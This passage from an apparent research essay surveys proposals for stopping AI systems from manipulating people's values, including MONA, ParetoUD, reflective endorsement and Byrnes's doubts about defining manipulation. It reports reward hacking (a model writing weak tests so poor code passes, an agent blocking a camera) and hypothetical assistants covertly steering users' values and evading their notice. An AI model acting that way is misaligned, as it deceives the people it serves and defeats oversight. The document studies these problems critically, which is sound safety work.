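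The remaining effect works in the opposite direction, because a short horizon can hide the harm that influence does. To illustrate Carroll and colleagues' clickbait example with invented numbers, suppose a trusting reader gets 5 units of enjoyment from a piece of news and 6 from clickbait. After a single piece of clickbait, the reader becomes disillusioned and gets only 2 from news and 3 from clickbait. A recommender that looks one step ahead always picks clickbait, since it gives more enjoyment than news both before and after the reader is disillusioned. Over ten steps, the reader's total enjoyment is $6 + 9 \times 3 = 33$, when ten pieces of news would have given 50.

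A recommender that looks one step further avoids this. Showing clickbait twice gives a reward of $6 + 3 = 9$, while news followed by clickbait gives $5 + 6 = 11$, so the recommender starts with news. If it makes a new two-step plan each time, it keeps choosing news and never shows clickbait. According to Carroll and colleagues, avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

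The best horizon length for Bob is therefore wrong for the reader. A designer who knew exactly how people react to conspiracy theories and to clickbait could choose a suitable horizon for each, but a real recommender shows both kinds of content to the same people. Carroll and colleagues conclude that no horizon is guaranteed to remove every incentive to influence people.

A short horizon also helps little if the person gives the rating after being influenced. Carroll and colleagues consider an objective that scores everything by the person's final values, and suggest that the usual way of training chatbots on human comparisons resembles it. Under this objective, turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist benefits the agent even with a horizon of one step, because Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when he gives the score. Williams and colleagues' therapy chatbot, which learned from ratings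 of single replies, loosely fits this pattern.

It can be hard to tell whether a system is short-sighted. Krueger and colleagues found that agents rewarded only for the current round learned to cooperate. A designer who relies on a short horizon therefore has to check the agent that the training algorithm produced as well as the objective.

### Approval in place of long-term planning

Short-sighted agents are also less useful, because many tasks require steps that help only later, such as writing tests before writing a program. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) proposed *MONA* (myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval) to recover some of that usefulness. They train the agent on each step separately, so it never learns from the later effects of its actions. An overseer, who may be a person or another model, adds to the reward for each step according to how useful the step is likely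 to be. The agent can then take actions that help in the long run, as long as the overseer can see in advance why they would.

Suppose Alice's assistant considers signing her up for the year of burger messages. Ordinary reinforcement learning would reward this if she ended up easier to please, even if nobody understood why it worked. Under MONA, the assistant's reward depends only on the overseer's opinion of the sign-up itself, not on whether Alice becomes easier to please. An overseer who wants her to eat well would presumably rate the sign-up poorly.

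In one of their experiments, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary training taught it to write tests so easy that poor programs passed. MONA discouraged this by not rewarding the model at the testing stage for making its later work easier. In another experiment, set in a grid world, an ordinary agent learned to block a camera to collect more reward than the designers intended, and the MONA agent did not.

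These experiments are useful evidence that a designer can remove the reward for a multi-step plan. They are only indirect evidence about changing values, because the tests and the camera have no values. A person who changes during training might react to the agent in ways that neither experiment includes, and the overseer might not recognise a step that will gradually change her.

The agent could also influence the overseer. MONA removes the benefit of influencing the overseer now to win approval later, but the agent can still gain by misleading the overseer into approving its current answer. MONA seems more promising than Harms's weights against slow manipulation, because it stops the agent from learning from long-term results, while his weights leave those results in the score. However, it relies on the overseer to judge which influences are acceptable, and Harms had no formula for that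 either.

### An untested proposal

Wiblin reports that by October 2025 no benchmarks, training runs or papers had tested Harms's 2024 proposal in practice, and that effectively nobody was working on corrigibility full time. By his account, then, the time weights, a small and unfinished part of that proposal, had no experimental support either. Potham and Harms's research plan doesn't show how an agent with these weights would behave.

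Harms said his measures would take too much computation to use at any realistic scale. To train a corrigible agent, he thought it better to have it imitate carefully chosen examples of corrigible behaviour than maximise an approximation of his formula. That may explain why he didn't build a test himself.

A grid world would be enough for a first test, though, if it had a few days, a principal who changes her instructions, and a clock that the agent can read or tamper with. Researchers would have to replace the flawed measure of power, perhaps with the version that drops the subtracted term. They could then check whether the agent switches to the new order at the predicted level of confidence, and whether it leaves the clock alone the night before. I expect it would pass the first check. The second depends on how $Q$ interprets Monday's order, so a designer could learn a good deal by varying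 $Q$ and seeing which versions lead the agent to stop the clock.

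## Telling manipulation from legitimate influence

A baseline of any length can show how far Alice's values have moved, but not whether the change was acceptable. Suppose the philosophy course she ordered, which raised the probability that she cares deeply about animals from 0.1 to 0.6, gave the arguments for and against eating meat. Now suppose instead that she asks for nothing, and for three months the assistant slips slaughterhouse clips into her feed on evenings when she is lonely and hides the replies from farmers. The probability again rises from 0.1 to 0.6. Harms's similarity factor is 0.47 in both cases, and any other measure that compares only these two distributions must also give the same result for both.

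Most people would call the first case teaching and the second propaganda. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a common version of this distinction. Manipulation influences people without their full awareness, while rational persuasion uses honest arguments, so that people authentically endorse what they come to believe. The report adds that researchers disagree about how to apply it. A designer needs a criterion that separates the two cases and that a machine can apply without supervision.

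### A veto for every possible Alice

Carroll and colleagues tried to avoid deciding which influence is legitimate. They call a policy unambiguously desirable if every set of values the person could come to have rates it at least as highly as doing nothing:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t R_\theta(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})\Big] \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\Big[\sum_t R_\theta(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})\Big] \quad \text{for every } \theta \in \Theta.$$

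Here $\Theta$ contains every cognitive state that some policy could produce. Doing nothing always passes, so the ParetoUD objective adds a second condition. Among the policies that pass, the agent must choose one that can't be improved for one set of values without worsening it for another.

Suppose caring about animals would lead Alice to give up meat. That would leave her 4 worse off by her indifferent values and 5 better off by her caring ones. She also enjoys the philosophy course, which is worth 1 by either set of values.

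| What the assistant does | By indifferent Alice's values | By caring Alice's values | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Orders her groceries on time | +1 | +1 | Yes |
| Teaches the course | −3 | +6 | No |
| Runs the campaign | −4 | +5 | No |

The assistant orders the groceries and leaves her values alone. This is safe, but the assistant rejects the lesson for the same reason as the campaign. If indifferent Alice lost only 0.5 by giving up meat, the lesson would pass and the campaign would fail. That looks right, but the campaign would fail only because she didn't enjoy it. If the clips were entertaining enough to be worth 1, the campaign would pass too.

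Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their reward functions can only indirectly represent what a person thinks about being influenced. They suggest letting people rate the change from one set of values to another, so Alice could object to the campaign however entertaining it was. Someone would still have to find out what she thinks about being changed before the assistant could influence her answer.

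The main drawback of ParetoUD is that doing nothing may be the only policy that passes, as in the example of Bob and the conspiracy theories. Kanwal and Tran expect this to be common in real settings. The definition of $\Theta$ makes it more likely as AI becomes more persuasive. If the assistant can turn Alice into someone who detests philosophy, that version of Alice can veto the lesson, even if the assistant would never create her. Carroll and colleagues reply that where no action is unambiguously good, developers should perhaps ask whether to build the system at all. That advice is reasonable for a conspiracy feed, but the same standard would rule out most schools.

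### What Alice would conclude in the end

Another approach is to ask what Alice would want if she had unlimited time and good conditions to think. Influence counts as advice if it moves her towards that conclusion and as manipulation if it moves her away from it. The best-known version is Eliezer Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, a 2004 proposal to act on what people would want if they knew more and had thought further. The premise is that people can be wrong about what they value and that reflection would correct them.

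This criterion allows Alice to grow, but it can't distinguish the lesson from the campaign because it depends only on the values she ends up with, which are the same in both cases. If she would come to care about animals on reflection, the campaign counts as good advice, including the lonely evenings. If she wouldn't, her philosophy teacher's lesson counts as manipulation.

Byrnes thinks the idea is worth considering but raises other doubts. A person might go mad if they had infinite time to think. It is unclear how many people would reach true beliefs by reflecting, or whether we would be happy with the results. An agent that served Alice's idealised self might also refuse an order from the real Alice. Carroll and colleagues add that an agent can drive someone away from the values it is maximising, as Derek's assistant did when it made him a poet.

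Kanwal and Tran use a more modest test, which they call reflective endorsement: the person should not much regret what happened, judging by the values they hold at the end. This is easier to measure, since a researcher can wait and ask. But successful manipulation would also pass the test. Byrnes notes that a brainwashed person is by definition happy to have been brainwashed, so the judgement should ideally come beforehand.

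A comment on his post outlines a way round this, which the commenter attributes to the Alignment Research Center, a research organisation. The agent considers the future selves that each of its possible actions would produce, and acts only if those selves approve on the whole. Each self can ask an honest AI what happened in the other histories. The Alice who watched the clips might approve of the campaign, but the Alices who took the course, read a novel or went for a walk outvote her. Unlike ParetoUD, this method doesn't give any single Alice a veto.

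The voting rule matters a great deal, though. In the comment's example, one powerful experience would make a person care more about cats, and no experience would have the opposite effect. If half the future selves have had that experience, the person should probably move halfway, but the proposal doesn't set the proportion at half. The commenter is unsure of having understood the proposal, but guesses that it would give terrible results with a very superintelligent agent unless people could delegate their votes to an already trustworthy AI.

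### How the change happened

The lesson and the campaign differ in how they changed Alice, so several researchers try to tell manipulation from legitimate influence by how the change happens. Nora Ammann argues that a change of values is more legitimate the more the person determined it. In one of her examples, Elsa comes to love jazz because she joined a cult that venerates it and uses drugs and psychological pressure on its members. Plenty of people come to love jazz without any of this, and nobody thinks anything has gone wrong.

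Ammann starts from the premise that people's values are often unsettled and that working them out is part of life. People normally expect to change their beliefs to fit the world, and to change the world to fit their values. Once values can change too, it is no longer obvious whether the world or the values should change. An AI can therefore wrong people by causing illegitimate changes to their values, as Alice's campaign does, or by preventing legitimate ones, as an assistant would if it refused to teach her philosophy for fear of changing her.

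Self-determination gives the right answer for both of Alice's cases, since she asked for the course and could argue with it, but didn't know about the campaign. In harder cases, choosing a change isn't enough to make it legitimate. One of Ammann's readers imagines a pill that pays a million dollars and makes the person who takes it 1% more like a mass murderer. Each pill makes the next one easier to accept, so someone could choose freely at every step and end up with appalling values. The same reader mentions antidepressants, which change people without any argument, though many people are right to take them. Ammann accepts that self-determination alone doesn't settle what makes a change legitimate.

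Two papers break manipulation into parts that a researcher might test for. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) defines manipulation by its process, as persuasion that deliberately subverts honesty, transparency and autonomy. Rational persuasion, by contrast, succeeds only if the evidence survives the person's own scrutiny. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) looks for a hidden objective that the user never agreed to and has no reason to suspect, exploitation of weaknesses, and targeting of an individual. Alice's campaign shows all of these signs.

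An agent could avoid most of them and still do something troubling. Suppose the assistant tells Alice that it wants her to care about animals, then spends a year sending her true, moving stories about pigs. It has hidden nothing, and she can check every fact. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that current frameworks can't reliably distinguish helpful support, legitimate persuasion and manipulation by AI agents.

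Sharma and colleagues' rules for classifying real conversations run into the same difficulty. They didn't count a value as distorted if the user had thought about the assistant's view, absorbed it and felt that it authentically represented their values, or if the conversation had helped the user put into words something they already valued. This seems a sensible way to avoid treating every change of mind as damage. But a skilled propagandist also tries to make people feel that a value is their own, so the first rule works best on clumsy manipulation. The rules also required the cause to lie in the conversation under review, so they could miss a campaign like Alice's, which took three months.

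A factual test can help in some cases. Kanwal and Tran require that an agent not increase the factual errors underlying a person's values. The campaign would fail this test if the clips led Alice to believe that a rare cruelty was standard practice, but it would pass if they showed standard practice accurately, however lonely she was when she watched them.

### An ordinary amount of influence

An agent can also infer from a request how much influence the person expects. A commenter on Harms's mathematical write-up proposed that an agent asked to teach philosophy should consider the various ways of teaching it and prefer a typical one. It shouldn't go out of its way to prevent the student from changing her mind, and it shouldn't steer her with carefully chosen framing. If the agent seemed likely to influence her much more or less than she expected, it should ask her first.

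This fits how people judge teachers. Alice expects a philosophy course to affect her views a little, and would be surprised if a grocery order did. It may also fit what people want from AI. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) reports that 18% of respondents opposed AI that advances a position and tries to influence users, making it the most disliked trait in the study. They objected because they thought people should make their own decisions and AI should be impartial. A philosophy course someone asked for can meet both conditions.

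Harms liked the proposal but worried about how the agent would use its allowance. He imagined a Propagandist who gives resources to agents that brainwash their principals into holding certain values. If Alice's request comes with permission to change her values by a certain amount, the agent could sell that change to the Propagandist and use the resources to serve her in other ways. Because the total amount of influence would still be ordinary, the agent also needs a rule about what kind of influence the request permits, which again requires telling manipulation from legitimate influence.

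Kanwal and Tran give a formal version of a budget. They limit the total distance between the person's expected preferences under the agent's policy $\pi$ and under a reference policy $\pi_0$:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T} d\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big) \leq B,$$

where $B$ is the budget. They also limit the distance at any one step. In their version, $\pi_0$ needn't mean doing nothing. For education, they suggest comparing the agent with a human tutor.

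Suppose a tutor's course would have raised Alice's probability of caring deeply about animals to 0.5. The assistant's course raises it to 0.6, which is 0.5 above the do-nothing baseline but only 0.1 above the tutor's result. The tutor is the fairer comparison, but the campaign's result is also only 0.1 away from the tutor's.

The sum also counts any remaining distance again at every step. If each step is a day and the budget is 10, a lasting difference of 0.1 uses up the budget in 100 days. To stay within it for a year, an assistant would have to teach Alice less effectively or make her unlearn part of the course. A designer could avoid this by counting only new changes, but earlier versions of that idea allowed slow manipulation when the baseline moved with the agent.

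Any standard based on what is ordinary also depends on current practice. If most AI tutors already nudge their students towards the company's favourite causes, that nudging is part of a typical course. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge a related limit of the no-intervention baseline, which can protect preferences produced by discrimination or addiction.

*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) suggests that the more power a system has over people's preferences, the more it should have to show that they endorse the result on reflection, know about the influence, and can contest and reverse it. The campaign would fail the requirement that people know about the influence. Reversibility is harder to require of the lesson, because Alice can't choose to forget a good argument.

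### Having no stake in the result

Perhaps a good teacher, unlike a propagandist, doesn't mind what the student ends up wanting. The assistant runs its campaign to make Alice care about animals, and would have tried something else if she hadn't responded to the clips. A philosophy teacher who only wanted to teach wouldn't change the lessons after learning that she still enjoyed bacon. On this view, an agent may give people information that changes their values, but may not choose the information in order to change them.

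Byrnes thinks this has merit and matches everyday judgements well. He rejects it because he most wants AI to discover important and surprising truths and explain them. An explainer has to notice where the listener is confused and plan how to clear up the confusion. Such planning aims to change beliefs, and beliefs affect what people want. An agent that didn't care at all whether Alice understood the argument about animals would probably teach her badly.

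One commenter proposed letting the agent aim for Alice to understand the arguments, but not for her to reach a particular conclusion. The agent would try to ensure that she could state the argument against eating meat and the best reply to it. If she understood both and still dismissed the argument out of prejudice, the agent would leave her alone. This seems the most useful of the proposals for an ordinary assistant, partly because an examiner can test whether a student understands an argument without asking what the student believes. The campaign would also fail this condition, because it hides one side.

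Another commenter pointed out that a conspiracy theorist can sincerely want people to understand. He may explain patiently and hide nothing, and he sees himself no differently than a good teacher does. The proposal therefore depends on the agent being right about which arguments deserve attention.

It also does not address influence that the assistant does not intend. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* lists advertisers, platform operators and developers among those who can shape an agent's behaviour through default settings or commercial incentives. Alice's assistant might have no preference about her values and still teach from a reading list that a meat company paid for. Even without a sponsor, an assistant that gives millions of people the same course may shift their values in the same direction. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) cites evidence that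 language models produce homogeneous outputs and make people's language more like theirs, but says that researchers still understand little about how AI agents reshape preferences.

### Is there anything precise to find?

After reviewing most of these ideas, Byrnes concluded in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* that manipulation probably has no precise definition that would help to align AI. He explains the failures by the way people think about free will:

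1. People intuitively treat a person's wants as the place where an explanation stops. Alice ordered the salad because she wanted it, and nothing further back made her want it.
2. They call someone manipulated when the explanation leads past that person to somebody else. If Bob lies about what a button does and Alice presses it, the press seems to be Bob's doing.
3. In reality, explanations never stop at a person's wants. Hormones, upbringing and circumstances cause them all, as well as other people.
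4. The better an observer can predict someone, the less sense it makes to ask whether a choice was really theirs. A very capable AI would predict Alice well enough to see the lesson and the campaign as two inputs with the same output.

Byrnes adds that people tend to call influence "counsel" when they approve of it and "manipulation" when they don't. Those who become good at influencing others usually keep doing it and call it inspiration or leadership. He expects an AI to do the same. If it had some other goal as well as a wish not to manipulate, it might gradually shift social norms towards that goal while regarding every step as helpful advice.

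The argument from free will is weaker than it first appears, because a concept that began in a mistaken picture of the world can still have a precise successor. One commenter defined a case of deception without mentioning free will, as one party predictably causing another to hold false beliefs, which the other then acts on in a way that serves the first party's preferences. This definition covers lies better than it covers true stories, such as those about pigs. Byrnes replied that he discussed free will only to show that a precise definition might not exist, and that his case rests on the review of proposals that follows. The review is real evidence that there is no precise definition, since many able people have looked for one, but it can't show that nobody will find one.

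In a more ambitious reply, a commenter whom another commenter calls John argues that a precise notion of manipulation must exist because general intelligence depends on it. He assumes that a general intelligence solves a problem by dividing it into smaller ones and passing these to copies of the same problem-solving process. Each copy could often do its own job better by taking over another's, but if they did this constantly, the system would never finish anything complicated. Any strong general intelligence must therefore have some way to stop its parts from manipulating each other, and different systems may arrive at the same solution. John admits that this argument doesn't reveal what the solution is.

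Byrnes doubts that minds have such separate parts. Suppose someone wants to look nice this evening and has ten minutes to dry a wool sweater. The dryer's hottest setting would dry it in time but shrink it. In his view, the wish to look nice stays in the background and affects the whole plan, so there is no drying module that must be prevented from deleting that wish. The original author replied that people do get absorbed in a subgoal and forget what it was for. Another commenter observed that a hungry person on the way to the shop will set a reminder to buy food but won't consider making themselves vomit in order to buy more. People evidently do rule out some ways of managing themselves, but nobody in the discussion could say exactly how.

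Even if John is right, his notion may not be the one Alice needs. A part of a problem-solver works well if the other parts leave its subgoal alone until the whole system changes it. The same rule applied to a person would protect Alice's present values from both the philosophy course and the campaign. Byrnes makes a similar point about an AI that wants only paperclips, which would avoid being manipulated by keeping its goal. Humans are still working out what they want, and they object to manipulation partly because it interferes with that.

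### Learning from examples

A designer without a definition of manipulation can still collect examples. Harms favours starting with a mixed set of conservative, uncontroversial ones. The designer would pick a small range of familiar tasks and try to list every form manipulation could take within them. Training would then push the agent strongly towards passivity everywhere else. Harms expects an early agent to generalise wrongly in many ways, but hopes it will err on the side of caution. Researchers could then permit more kinds of task one at a time.

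The reader who had complained about the similarity factor also worried that if the examples reflect several different ideas of manipulation, it may be a matter of luck which one the agent learns. In Alice's two cases, the lesson was requested, honest, balanced and short, and the campaign was none of these. A model trained on such pairs could learn to track any one of these differences. The training data needs examples that separate them, such as an honest campaign that nobody requested or a requested course that leaves out one side, and these are the cases people disagree about.

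*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) gives an example of written guidance for such training. Its description of non-manipulation allows evidence, demonstration and well-reasoned argument, but rules out exploiting people's biases or manipulating their emotions. A separate value, epistemic autonomy, favours presenting several perspectives and encouraging people to check for themselves, and rules out propaganda and undisclosed nudging. The philosophy course meets both standards, while the campaign violates both. The openly declared year of pig stories is harder to classify because it uses true evidence to produce strong feelings. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* also warns that models may pick up manipulative strategies from the human writing in their training data, which could work against the guidance.

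Several of Byrnes's commenters think that human judgement is good enough to tell manipulation from legitimate influence. Alice could tell her assistant not to influence her in any way she would consider manipulative, and to report doubtful cases. One commenter imagined an AI that is fond of pink ponies and admits that it keeps presenting futures full of them in a flattering light, so Alice could tell it to stop. A critic answered that an AI that really wanted ponies would look for ways to influence Alice that she wouldn't see as manipulation, and might steer her away from asking about it at all. Whether her instruction works depends on whether the AI wants to follow it more than it wants ponies, and the instruction can't ensure that.

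Harms's insistence that the agent stay passive outside familiar tasks offers some protection here, because the agent has fewer chances to search for kinds of influence that nobody has thought of. But it would also delay useful work. A course in moral philosophy is meant to affect what people care about, so it would be among the last things the researchers permitted, and Alice would need a human teacher until then. The researchers would also have to decide when the agent was ready to teach the course. If they had spent the years before that decision talking to AI systems every day, their own idea of an acceptable lesson might have shifted, which is the gradual change that Byrnes fears.
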